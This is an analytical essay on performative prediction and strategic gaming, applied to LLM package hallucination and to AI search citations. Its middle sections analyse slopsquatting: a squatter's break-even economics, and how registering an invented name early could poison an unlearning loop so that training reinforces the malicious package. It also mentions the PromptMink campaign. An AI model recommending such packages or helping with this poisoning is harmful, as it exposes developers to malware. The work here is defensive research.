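A provider that finds people gaming its model can train a new version on the data they have changed. People then adapt to the new version, and the provider has to retrain. Retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to each change in the model, but if they respond strongly, the provider keeps overcorrecting. Even when retraining settles, the final model is often not the best one the provider could have released.

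Researchers study this feedback as performative prediction, and it can arise without anyone cheating. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that reports little traffic on a road and so sends drivers there until the road fills up, making the forecast wrong. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, and therefore shows it prominently, makes its own forecast come true.

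*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes drift that a model causes from drift that comes from outside, such as an ageing population in a hospital's data. Retraining is the usual remedy for both. It suits outside drift well because updating the model doesn't change how the population ages, but manipulators do react to the update.

### Stable models and optimal models

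Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once someone deploys that model. The function D is the *distribution map*. If Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data D, there are two ways to define a good model:

- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, so that θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ. Retraining leaves it unchanged.
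- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss after the world has responded to it, so that θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The data stay fixed as θ varies in the first definition but change with θ in the second. In strategic classification, D(θ) contains everyone's features after their best response to θ, and the performatively optimal model is the leader's best choice in the leader-follower game.

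How strongly the world responds is its *sensitivity*, a number ε such that

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models θ and θ′.

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε = 0.5, changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most half a unit.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is below γ/β. The loss is γ-strongly convex in the model, which means it curves upwards around its minimum at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ. It is also β-smooth in the data, so its slope at any given model changes by at most β when the data move by one unit.

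The proof starts with two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this change in slope can move the minimum by at most (εβ/γ) · d. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. After k rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the initial distance.

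### How much to rely on a source

Suppose an AI search engine chooses how much to rely on a popular forum, θ ≥ 0. Its gain is θz − θ²/2, where z is the average quality of the forum's posts and θ²/2 is a rising penalty for depending on one source. As the engine relies more on the forum, manipulators post more, which lowers the average quality to z = 10 − aθ. A negative z means that the average post misleads.

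An engine that takes z as given does best with θ = z. Each retraining therefore sets the new θ to the quality that the previous θ left behind, or to 0 if that quality is negative. In this example γ and β are both 1 and the sensitivity is a, so the theorem promises convergence if a is below 1. The table starts from an engine that ignores the forum, and gives the gain after the manipulators have responded:

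| | θ (a = 0.5) | Quality | Gain | θ (a = 1.2) | Quality | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1st retraining | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | −2 | −70 |
| 2nd | 5 | 7.5 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3rd | 7.5 | 6.25 | 18.8 | 10 | −2 | −70 |
| 4th | 6.25 | 6.88 | 23.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Where it ends | 6.67 | 6.67 | 22.2 | never settles | | |
| Optimal model | 5 | 7.5 | 25 | 2.94 | 6.47 | 14.7 |

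With a = 0.5, retraining settles at 6.67. It reaches the optimal model, θ = 5, on the way, but leaves it because retraining fits the model to the manipulators' last response, while finding the optimum requires accounting for their next one. At θ = 5, the posts have an average quality of 7.5. A strength of 7.5 would gain 28.1 on those posts, so the engine raises θ to 7.5. The manipulators then respond, quality drops to 6.25, and the gain falls to 18.8.

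Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two effects *learning* (doing well on the current data) and *steering* (moving the data somewhere better). If the engine moves from the stable 6.67 to 5, it loses 1.4 on the existing posts. Manipulators then lose interest, the quality rises, and the engine gains 4.2. Data from the stable model can't reveal this gain, because they show that 6.67 is the best choice for the existing posts. This is why the survey compares stable models to echo chambers.

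With a = 1.2, the engine swings between full reliance and none, and loses 70 every second round. A stable model exists at θ = 4.55, but retraining reaches it only if it starts exactly there. An engine that accounted for the response would set θ to about 2.9 and gain 14.7.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that a stable model and an optimal model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The bound is useful when ε is tiny, but it can be very loose. If θ stays between 0 and 10 in the forum example, L is 10, and with a = 0.5 the bound is also 10, the width of the whole range, while the actual distance is 1.67.

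The school from the previous section can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it starts with a bar of 60, later learns which applicants were qualified, and adjusts the bar each year in whole points. In the first year, applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 all report 60. Nearly everyone who reported exactly 60 turns out to be unqualified, so the school raises the bar to 61, and the applicants follow. This continues until the bar reaches 65. By then half of the applicants who report exactly 65 are qualified, and according to that year's data, a bar of 66 would turn away more qualified applicants than unqualified ones. The school therefore stops at 65 and gets 5% of its decisions wrong, although a bar of 70 would produce no errors. A bar of 70 is also stable, so the outcome depends on where the school starts.

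### When the conditions fail

Each condition of the theorem is necessary, in the sense that retraining can fail to converge if any one is missing.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, even a very weak response can prevent retraining from converging. In Perdomo and colleagues' counterexample, the model's parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, its loss is βyθ, and the outcome y moves to εθ. A slightly positive y makes −1 the best choice, and a slightly negative y makes 1 the best choice, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Strong convexity prevents this because it makes the best model change gradually with the data. Without smoothness, a small shift in the data can greatly change the slope of the loss, and the argument about shrinking distances no longer holds.

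The response itself can also jump. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½ and 0 if it predicts ½ or more. No prediction is right, so no stable model exists, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. Their argument amounts to drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right. An unbroken line has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome, but a line with a jump can skip it.

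A stable model is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider can confirm a model is stable by collecting data after deployment and checking that retraining returns the same model. To confirm that a model is optimal, the provider would have to know how the world would respond to every other model. An optimal model is also hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues show that the loss after the world responds can curve downward, with its lowest points at the edges of the range, even when every condition for retraining to converge holds.

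### Delay, memory and neural networks

Real providers rarely retrain fully on unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining also converges when the provider makes a single small adjustment per round, under a stricter limit on ε. With finite samples, retraining ends up only near the stable model.

If the world takes time to respond, retraining can settle where it otherwise wouldn't. In the forum example with a = 1.2, suppose manipulators move the quality only halfway to the level they are heading for in each round. Starting from a quality of 10, retraining now gives 10, 4, 4.6 and 4.54, and settles at 4.55 instead of swinging. Stability doesn't guarantee good performance, though. The gain there is only 10.3, compared with 14.7 for the optimal model.

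The basic theory also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, that the environment responds to each model as if nobody had deployed one before. Later work lets the data depend on earlier models as well. That fits invented names better, because a squatter's package can stay in the registry long after the model has stopped recommending it, so the provider could not restore the registry by going back to an old model.

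Neural networks violate strong convexity because their loss has many valleys when plotted against their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by analyzing the loss as a function of the model's predictions. Common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the predictions, and people respond to the predictions rather than the parameters. If that response is weak enough, retraining converges to stable predictions or close to them.

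In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data move, the χ² divergence. It is finite only if both distributions have the same support, meaning that neither model's deployment can produce data that would be impossible under the other. Their simulation meets this condition. In it, users change a few details of posts that a platform's filter has rejected and submit them again. All the altered posts were possible before, and the filter only changes how common they are.

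A provider can also try to learn how attackers respond and use that to aim directly for the optimal model. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort methods by how much the provider knows about the distribution map. A provider that knows enough to simulate the response can train a nearly optimal model before releasing anything. Otherwise, it has to estimate the map from past deployments, and errors in the estimate carry over into the model.

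In the forum example, two observations are enough. The engine that swings between strengths of 0 and 10 has already recorded a quality of 10 at strength 0 and −2 at strength 10. If quality falls in a straight line between them, then a = 1.2 and the optimal strength is 2.9. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this optimum because it uses only the latest round. In practice, it is hard to know the shape of the curve and to separate the manipulators' effect from everything else that changes a forum's quality.

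### A package that appears overnight

Competition between web pages may fit the theory fairly well, since many publishers each change their pages a little. Slopsquatting doesn't fit, because a squatter registers a name only once its expected gain exceeds the cost. If that happens when the name appears in 0.1% of the relevant answers, a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% turns an unregistered name into one that installs malware. Two almost identical models can therefore produce registries that differ by a whole package, so no value of ε is large enough to cover the change. The new package also breaks the condition for neural networks, because the chance of installing malware under that name rises from zero.

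This removes the guarantee, but retraining doesn't have to swing back and forth. The search engine returns to the forum because good posts are useful to it, but a provider gains nothing from bringing back an invented name. Registrations may also change the data more smoothly in bulk than one at a time. If each one affects only a small part of the data, the shrinking argument still keeps retraining near one model, to within roughly the size of the jumps. That would describe the average well enough, but not the damage, which comes from individual names.

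A more basic problem is that the attack may not affect ordinary retraining at all. The theory assumes the attackers' response shows up in the loss, but a language model learns from text, and text about programming seldom records who registered a package last week.

A provider that does use the registry to measure how often a model invents package names can mistake an attack for an improvement in the model. Suppose the model names 100 packages, four of which don't exist. If a squatter registers one of the four, the measured error rate falls from 4% to 3% because that package now exists.

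### Unlearning invented names

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed a method that trains a finished model to stop inventing package names. They call it adaptive unlearning. It works in a loop:

1. The model answers programming prompts, then lists the packages that its code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index and labels it as real or invented.
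3. Training makes the tokens of real names more likely and those of invented names less likely. It holds all other tokens close to where they were.
4. Once a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues with the new wording.

The loss in step 3 is a weighted sum of three parts, one for each kind of token:

L = 1.00 · L_real + 1.25 · L_invented + 1.00 · L_other.

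Spracklen and colleagues added the last part after an early version without it had badly damaged the model's coding ability.

In tests on two DeepSeek-Coder models, the method cut the share of invented names from 21.23% to 2.56% in the smaller model (7 billion parameters) and from 27.75% to 6.13% in the larger one (16 billion). The best of the older unlearning methods tested reduced the shares to 7.2% and 13.75%. On standard coding tests, the smaller model's average rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

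Both halves of the training matter. The smaller model still invented 12.1% of names when it learned only to favour real ones, and 12.4% when it learned only to avoid invented ones. Training also worked better when the model reused its answers before producing new ones. The rate fell to 4.0% when each batch was used for 14 passes, but stayed at 13.8% when the model produced new answers after every pass. Spracklen and colleagues explain that constantly replacing the answers left the model chasing a moving target. The data shifted because the model's own answers changed, with no attacker involved.

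The test was fairly narrow. The researchers trained on only 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 prompts, two rewordings of each. The effect survived the change of wording, but the researchers didn't test it on programming tasks outside the training set, which are what most users will ask about.

### When the attacker registers first

The loop relies on the registry to determine which packages are real, and Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this. If a squatter registers an invented name before the provider saves its copy of the index, the program labels the name as real, and training then makes the model recommend it more often. The loop gives no sign of this failure because nothing in it distinguishes a squatter's package from a legitimate one.

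Their results suggest that this effect could be strong. For one prompt about a web framework, training raised the probability of two real packages from near zero to near certainty. A squatted name with the same label might rise in the same way, though they didn't test a poisoned index. The provider's training would then help the attacker by raising p(n) in the squatter's sum.

The loop then has two stable outcomes for the same name. If nobody has registered it, training suppresses it, and a squatter has little reason to claim it later. But if a squatter registers the name first, training reinforces it, and every later check against the registry confirms that the package exists. This is an interpretation in terms of performative prediction, but it follows directly from how the labels work.

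Churilov notes that the precondition for this kind of poisoning does occur but is rare, since only about 1% of the invented names in that study were registered within six months. The share of poisoned recommendations could be higher, because a squatter would choose the names that models produce most often. A squatter who knew a provider used this method would also have more to gain from registering early.

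Spracklen and colleagues recommend an index that someone has audited for such registrations. An older copy of the index would also help, because squatters can't find out which names a new model invents until they can query it. But an older copy would lack legitimate packages published since then, so training would teach the model to avoid them. It would also still include names that squatters had already taken from earlier models. For npm, the program would also need a rule for the placeholders that replace removed malware, because a simple lookup would find them and label them as real.

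### Do invented names survive an update?

Adaptive unlearning deliberately targets invented package names. Providers also replace their models every few months for other reasons, and each replacement might make a squatter's collection of names useless. No published study seems to have asked successive versions of one model the same questions and counted how many of the invented names remained.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report the closest measurement in *The Ghost Couple*. They asked nine versions of Claude for short biographies of fictional experts, with 30 prompts per version. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. Sonnet 4.5, released four months later, and Sonnet 4.6 each used it in 6%. Elena Rodriguez, a name common in earlier versions' answers, still appeared in 16% of the answers from Claude Opus 4 but in none from the versions released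 after August 2025.

A habit this strong can therefore disappear within one update, but it doesn't always. In the Opus line, the share went from 30% to 16%, back to 30%, then to 23% and 10%. With 30 prompts, 30% is nine answers and 16% is five, so some of this variation is noise. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that Anthropic actively suppressed the names, but a change in training data made for other reasons could also explain the numbers.

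The names models give fictional people are an imperfect guide to the package names they make up. An invented volcano expert can have any surname, but a package name has to suit the task and follow naming conventions. Models may therefore repeat the same wrong package name more often than the same fictional person.

If public text or a common naming convention leads two companies' models to invent the same name, a new version from either company is likely to invent it too. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) compares the names that different models invent for crates, the packages of the programming language Rust. On average, two models shared about 44% of their mistakes over module names but only 16% of their other inventions, so the module mistakes would probably survive an update more often.

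Most invented skill names came from only one setup. *Skills That Don't Exist* counted 5,669 different names, and only 410 of them came from two or more of the 12 setups. Those 410 made up 15.3% of all invented recommendations. Names were much more consistent within a single model. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name for a prompt in 7.8 of 10 tries.

Low overlap between models is easy to misread because even one model doesn't repeat itself perfectly. In the rerun test from the first large measurement, an invented name had roughly an even chance of returning on each try. Two runs that each produced 100 names would then share about 50, or a third of the 150 different names. The 17.6% overlap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is still low against that baseline, but the two models differ less than the figure alone suggests. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini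 share 344 of 1,005 names, or 34%, about what two runs of one model might produce. The baseline is rough because it comes from older models and ignores names that return in answers to a different question.

After an update, a model probably stops producing many of the names that only it invented but keeps producing most of the names that other models also invent. If a squatter holds a name that the model stops producing, N in the squatter's sum counts only the questions that users ask before the update. If a provider replaced its model every three months instead of every twelve, N would fall to about a quarter, as long as users switched to the new version promptly. But people can keep running old versions of open models on their own computers, and the squatter can sample the new version for about the same price as the old one.

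Names that an older model favored can also persist outside the model. Someone uploaded 1,655 papers from journals that don't exist to Zenodo, a public research archive, almost all of them in March and April 2026. Brzozowski and Chung found that the most frequent author name was Elena Vasquez, which appeared on 77 of the papers. The uploads came about a year after the release of the Claude version that used the name most.

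## Does making outputs random protect the model?

Randomness can protect a decision rule from the people subject to it, but it does much less against squatters, who profit when a model keeps giving the same wrong name. Squatters don't need to predict any single answer because they profit from all the answers together. Spreading the same errors over more names hurts them only if each extra name costs them something.

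### A lottery around the bar

The applicants to the imaginary school would raise their reported scores by up to 10 points to get in, so faking one point is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of admission by more than 10 percentage points. Braverman and Garg studied rules that give each score a probability of admission. Suppose the school admits nobody at 55 or below, raises the chance of admission by 10 percentage points for each further point, and admits everyone from 65 up. Faking a point then raises an applicant's chance by at most 10 percentage points, so nobody gains by faking.

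The school still makes mistakes, because it admits some applicants between 55 and 60 and turns away some between 60 and 65. On average it gets a quarter of the decisions in that range wrong, or 2.5% of all decisions. Braverman and Garg compare rules by their *efficiency*, which is accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste, with effort measured as a share of what admission is worth:

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Wasted effort | Efficiency |
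|---|---|---|---|
| Bar at 60 | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| Bar at 65 | 5% | 1.25% | 93.75% |
| Bar at 70 | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| Lottery from 55 to 65 | 2.5% | 0 | 97.5% |

For a broad class of costs, this kind of lottery provably always achieves the highest possible efficiency. The chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of faking, so everyone shows their true features.

Accepting some people at random can also work where raising the cutoff fails. In one example, half the people are qualified and have a high score, and the other half are unqualified and have a low one. Faking the high score uses up half the benefit of being accepted. Any rule without randomness is right for only 50% of people, because the unqualified fake the high score whenever it gets them accepted. If the rule accepts everyone with a high score and a random half of those with a low one, faking has no net benefit, and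 the rule is right for 75%.

The school would find it hard to keep its promise to use a lottery. Once everyone reports honestly, it can see who is below 60, and it would make fewer mistakes by replacing the lottery with a bar of 60. Braverman and Garg proved that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one creates this temptation. If applicants expect the school to give in, they will start faking again. With many schools, each has even less reason to keep its promise, because applicants respond to the whole market. The law may also require that identical applicants get identical outcomes.

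They suggest using noisy information instead. An exam score depends partly on how well someone slept, and a school that sees only the score can't remove that randomness. In the example with two scores, the right kind of noise lets a fixed rule reach the same 75% without relying on a promise.

### Mixing two rules

Braverman and Garg considered only a single feature, such as a test score. Geary and Gouk allow any number of features and any kind of rule. In their version, the institution publishes a mixture of rules, with a probability for each, and draws one separately for every decision. People know the mixture but not which rule they will face. The best mixture is always at least as good as the best single rule, because a mixture can put all its probability on one rule.

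To say when a mixture is strictly better, they take two rules f and f′ and use each half the time. Let R be a rule's error rate after people have responded to it, and let E be the amount by which that error rate exceeds the best single rule's. The mixture beats every single rule exactly when

R(f) + R(f′) − 2·R(mixture) > E(f) + E(f′).

The left side is what mixing saves, and the right side is what the institution gives up by using rules that may not be the best. This condition is little more than a restatement of the claim. A second theorem is more informative, because it traces the saving to three ways in which a mixture discourages gaming:

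- *Dilution*: someone whom both rules reject could afford to game either one, but gaming both isn't worth the cost. They pick one and get in half the time instead of always.
- *Deterrence*: gaming a single rule would be worthwhile if it guaranteed acceptance, but it isn't worthwhile for a 50% chance. The person does nothing.
- *Settling*: one rule already accepts the person and the other doesn't. With a 50% chance in hand, the person doesn't find it worthwhile to game the other rule.

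All three also affect qualified people who would have to game a rule to get in. Mixing reduces the expected errors about an unqualified person by as much as it increases them about a qualified person in the same position, so it helps only if most of the people it discourages are unqualified.

Geary and Gouk illustrate dilution with a group of unqualified people who have qualified people on either side of them. A single threshold can accept only one side, and all the unqualified people can fake their way past it, so the error rate is 61%. An equal mixture of a left and a right threshold lowers the error rate to 50%. But qualified people are now also accepted only half the time, so the mixture is no more accurate than tossing a coin or accepting everyone. The example explains the mechanism well enough but doesn't show much of a benefit.

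Their example of deterrence is more convincing. The qualified people form a disc, the unqualified form a ring around it, and each rule is a parabola that the institution can rotate around the centre. By symmetry, each rule used alone has an error rate of 43%. The best mixture of two has an error rate of 34%, because many unqualified people could get past either parabola but not both.

Geary and Gouk also tested mixtures on data about credit card fraud, loan applicants and house prices. The rules were decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. They compared the best pair of trees they found with the best single tree, and varied how hard it was to change a feature. When changes were very hard, nobody gamed the mixture or the single tree, and the two did about equally well. When changes were very easy, everybody got past both, and accuracy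 fell to 50%. In between, the mixture was more accurate by up to 13 percentage points on the fraud data, 8 on the loan data and 15 on the house prices.

These gains are the largest across 50 cost levels and come from a single split of the data, so a typical gain would be smaller. At one cost level on the loan data, the mixture did worse, because the researchers picked the pair of trees on one part of the data and tested it on another. Using more than two trees added little.

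### Why hiding the rule doesn't last

An institution could also use one fixed rule and keep it secret. Geary and Gouk tested this by telling people the six candidate trees but not which one was in use. People went through the process one after another and reported their decisions to everyone else, and 5% of the reports were wrong.

At first the secret tree did at least as well as the openly published mixture, and on the loan and housing data it did much better. But as people pooled their observations, they learned how to get past it. On the fraud data, the tree lost its advantage within 100 observations and ended up less accurate than the mixture. The mixture kept its advantage even when people knew exactly what was in it, because they still couldn't predict which rule they would face next.

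In a further test, people gamed a rule only if they could satisfy every candidate rule they still considered possible. On two of the three datasets, they learned too little from watching decisions alone to find the secret tree. But when people had a 5% chance of deliberately testing a point on which the candidates disagreed, the secret tree's accuracy fell on all three datasets.

Outsiders can test a language model in this way far more easily than a bank's rule, because anyone with an account can ask a model thousands of questions, while a loan applicant sees only a few decisions. Churilov's estimate of about $1,160 for 200,000 answers suggests that hiding a model's habits would delay a squatter only briefly. Randomness doesn't rely on secrecy in the same way, since even someone who knows the exact probabilities can't predict what the next user will get. That uncertainty deters a loan applicant,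 but a squatter doesn't need to make that prediction.

### A squatter earns the average

An applicant's result depends on one random output, but a squatter registers a name once and profits from every answer that contains it. Over many answers, the number of users who see the name is nearly predictable, even though each answer is random. If the name appears in 1% of 100,000 independent answers, about 1,000 users will see it, and chance will rarely change that number by more than 60 or so.

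Dilution also works differently. It hurts applicants because they can't afford to game both rules, but a squatter can simply register both names if registration is cheap. To see how much the price matters, take a simpler version of the squatter's sum. A share h of the N requests a month end with an attempt to install an invented name, and the model uses m such names equally often. An installation is again worth v, and each name costs k to find and register. Registering a name then pays as long as

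N · h · v / m > k.

Take N = 100,000, h = 4% and v = $1. These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation covers one month. Users then try to install invented names 4,000 times a month, and a squatter who registers every name earns:

| Number of names (m) | Installations per name | Profit if k = $5 | Profit if k = $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | $3,995 | $3,999.90 |
| 100 | 40 | $3,500 | $3,990 |
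| 800 | 5 | $0 | $3,920 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | not worth registering | $3,200 |
| 40,000 | 0.1 | not worth registering | $0 |

Squatting stops being profitable at 800 names if each costs $5 to register, and at 40,000 if each costs 10 cents. Below the break-even number, spreading the model's errors over more names raises the squatter's registration costs but doesn't make users safer, because the squatter still gets all 4,000 installations. If the package stays online for six months instead of one, the break-even number is six times as high.

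Uploading a package to PyPI or npm is free, so k is mostly the cost of finding the name. Churilov's estimate works out to about 0.6 cents per answer. If 4% of answers contain an invented name, finding one takes 25 answers and costs about 15 cents. At that cost, searching for new names in this example would stop being profitable at around 28,000 names, even though registration is free. Squatters could find names for less by sharing lists or guessing from naming patterns.

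Spreading is much more useful when there is a limit on how many names a squatter can hold. If outsiders can register only 50 of the 800 names, they can reach 6.25% of the attempted installations, or 250 a month. If there were only 50 names in total, the same limit would achieve nothing, because they could register all of them. Registry measures that restrict registrations or raise k therefore work better when a model spreads its errors more evenly.

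Real models don't spread their invented names evenly. In an experiment in *Skills That Don't Exist*, the top 500 invented names made up 57% of all invented recommendations, so a squatter limited to 500 names could still reach more than half of those recommendations. Churilov's counts are similarly uneven. If they were scaled to 100,000 answers from the five models together, each of the 104 names that all five invent would appear about 13 times on average, and each of the other names less than once. If a squatter earned $1 per installation and paid $5 per name, many of the shared names would be worth registering, but few of the others would. The shared names account for 42% of the mentions, so a $5 fee would still leave a large part of the problem.

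### What temperature changes

A provider can most easily make a model's outputs more random by raising its temperature. Compared with a temperature of 1, a temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 2 therefore takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, which increases the probabilities of the least likely tokens by the largest factor.

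In the earlier example, each of a name's four tokens has a 95% probability, and the name appears in 81% of answers. If each token has a single alternative with the remaining 5%, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of each token in the name to 81%. The whole name still appears in 44% of answers, so a squatter would find it within a few questions.

If 1,000 unlikely tokens share the 5% instead, the same change lowers the likely token's probability from 95% to 12%. The name would then almost never appear in full. But temperature normally applies to the whole answer, so the model would rarely write correct code either.

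Experiments suggest that higher temperatures mostly produce more invented names. Spracklen and colleagues found that OpenAI's models invented slightly more package names as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, and far more between 1 and the maximum of 2, where the rate reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the highest settings they named more invented packages than real ones. *HalluDial* (2024), which measured false statements in conversations, also found that the rate stayed fairly stable and then rose suddenly as the temperature increased.

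*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared a temperature of 1 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Across eight small open models and four programming languages, greedy decoding lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 25.6%. The models also named fewer packages, and for Python the number of invented names fell by about half, from roughly 19,800 to 9,200. Of the methods tested, greedy decoding offered the best average balance between avoiding invented names and recommending useful packages.

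The effect differed a lot between models. For the smallest DeepSeek model, greedy decoding raised the share of invented names in Rust from 49.1% to 70.7%. For two other models, the published rates with and without greedy decoding are identical to the last decimal in all four languages. That would be very unlikely if the models had run with different settings, so the average difference is less reliable than it looks.

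*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* found that such settings hardly affected how often models invented Rust packages. Its results may differ from those of the comparison with greedy decoding because it included larger commercial models and looked at packages in the code they wrote, while the comparison used lists of packages from small models.

A squatter cares more about how often the same name comes back, and there is less evidence about that. When Spracklen and colleagues ran each prompt ten more times, they didn't compare temperatures. Raj and Sahu had their tool retry at a higher temperature whenever it flagged a package name, and only 28 of 114 flagged runs passed on the second attempt. However, some of the flagged code was correct, and there was no comparison with a retry at the same temperature. The result shows that a little more randomness seldom removes the problem. It doesn't show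 whether the names become harder to predict, because a failed retry could have produced a different invented name.

A higher temperature can help the squatter even if it spreads the names, because it can raise h, the rate of wrong names. The break-even number of names is N·h·v/k, so if h doubles, the model has to use twice as many names before squatting becomes unprofitable. GPT-3.5's rate at the maximum temperature was more than five times its average in the main experiment. The model would have to use more than five times as many names to offset that increase, and more than five times as many users would get a wrong name.

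### What randomness costs

Randomness also makes a model harder to check. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing a name that appears in 1% of answers has to ask the same question about 300 times, or about 3,000 times if the name appears in 0.1% of answers. A squatter needs just as many tries to find a given name, but has to find only some of the names, while a defender who wants to block or reserve them has to find as many as possible.

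Random outputs also make results harder for developers to reproduce. If the same request produces a different package each time, a developer who reports a faulty answer may be unable to show it to anyone else, and two people on one project may end up with different software for the same task. A provider testing a new version also needs more samples to tell whether a change in the results is real. The provider can make a random run repeatable by saving the starting number of its random generator, but it has to keep that number secret from anyone who could use it to predict the answer.

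The main objection to randomizing decisions about people is that it is unfair, because two people with the same features may get different outcomes. Geary and Gouk acknowledge this, but reply that the realistic alternative is often a strict fixed rule, under which an institution knowingly rejects some qualified people, particularly those who find it hardest to adapt. That is reasonable, but it does little for the person who loses the draw. Geary and Gouk add that people will trust a lottery only if the institution runs it as announced, which may require outside audits or randomness that anyone can verify.

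### Choosing among good options

Geary and Gouk took their pairs of trees from a pool of rules that were all nearly as accurate as the best one, so choosing between them at random loses little accuracy. They expect mixtures to help most where several good rules rely on different features, because gaming one rule then helps little in getting past another.

A coding assistant can be in a similar position when several real packages do the same job. If five are equally suitable and it picks one at random, an attacker who controls one of them reaches a fifth of the users instead of possibly all of them. That could help against campaigns like PromptMink, in which attackers tried to get models to recommend the attackers' packages. It would help less if attackers could supply many of the packages the assistant chooses from, and the PromptMink attackers published 60. The assistant should therefore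 choose from a list that someone has checked.

Raising the temperature would be a poor way to vary which packages a model recommends. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that named a wider range of packages also tended to invent more of them. This correlation across models doesn't prove that variety causes the errors, but a provider can avoid the risk by having the model describe what it needs and letting ordinary software pick from a list of checked packages.

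There is no such choice among invented names, because all of them are wrong. If the model spreads its inventions over twice as many names, users remain just as exposed unless that makes squatting unprofitable. Inventing names half as often helps immediately. In the example, lowering h from 4% to 2% would cut attempted installations from 4,000 to 2,000 a month, and at $5 per name, squatting would stop being profitable at 400 names instead of 800.

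## Where does competition for an AI search engine's citations end up?

Nobody knows yet where competition for citations ends up. In some published models, publishers eventually stop rewriting their pages, and in others they never do. The outcome depends mostly on the assumptions about who adapts to whom and what each side can see. In several of the models, the rule that picks the best sources from today's pages can work poorly once publishers adapt to it.

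The experiments with rewritten and planted pages tested whether one manipulation works when nobody else responds to it. An equilibrium claim is about what publishers and the search engine do once each has adapted to the others. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no publisher can gain by changing its own page while the others keep theirs the same. Such an equilibrium can still be bad for users and even for the publishers, and some competitions don't have one.

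### A ranking rule that leaves questions unanswered

Most search engines follow the probability ranking principle, listing pages from most to least likely to be relevant. If the pages never change, this order serves users best under fairly mild conditions. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) examines whether it still does when publishers rewrite their pages in response to the ranking.

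In the simplest example, two publishers each write one page. Two thirds of users ask about topic A and one third about topic B, and users read only the top page. A page devoted to one topic is worth 1 to a reader who asked about it. A page that covers both topics is worth only c, because the reader has to find the relevant half. Each publisher earns the total value its readers get.

Ranking by relevance always puts a page devoted to the user's topic above one that covers both. If both publishers write about A, each comes first for half of the questions about A and earns 1/3. Switching to B would also earn 1/3. With c = 0.9, covering both topics would earn only 0.3, because that page would come first only for questions about B. Neither publisher gains by changing its page, so the third of users who ask about B find nothing.

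Now suppose that for 29% of questions about A, the engine ranks the page covering both topics above the page devoted to A. Covering both topics then earns 0.47 against a rival who writes only about A, so one publisher adds B to its page. Some users who ask about A get a slightly less convenient page, but the total value to users rises from 0.67 to 0.95. In another equilibrium, both publishers choose at random between the two kinds of page, and the total is 0.91.

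Ben Basat and colleagues compare ranking rules by their *price of anarchy*, which is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In this example, the lottery lowers it from 1.5 to 1.10. The lottery works because it raises a broader page's average earnings. Unpredictability alone wouldn't matter to a publisher, which, like a squatter, earns the average over many answers.

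Randomising helps only under certain conditions. If every page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well about everything, no rule has a better worst case than ranking by relevance. The same is true if pages can cover two topics but c is at most 1/3. For two topics, Ben Basat and colleagues proved that a lottery does better if c is above 1/2 and the popular topic's share of questions is at least two thirds but less than 2c/(1 + c), which is about 95% when c = 0.9.

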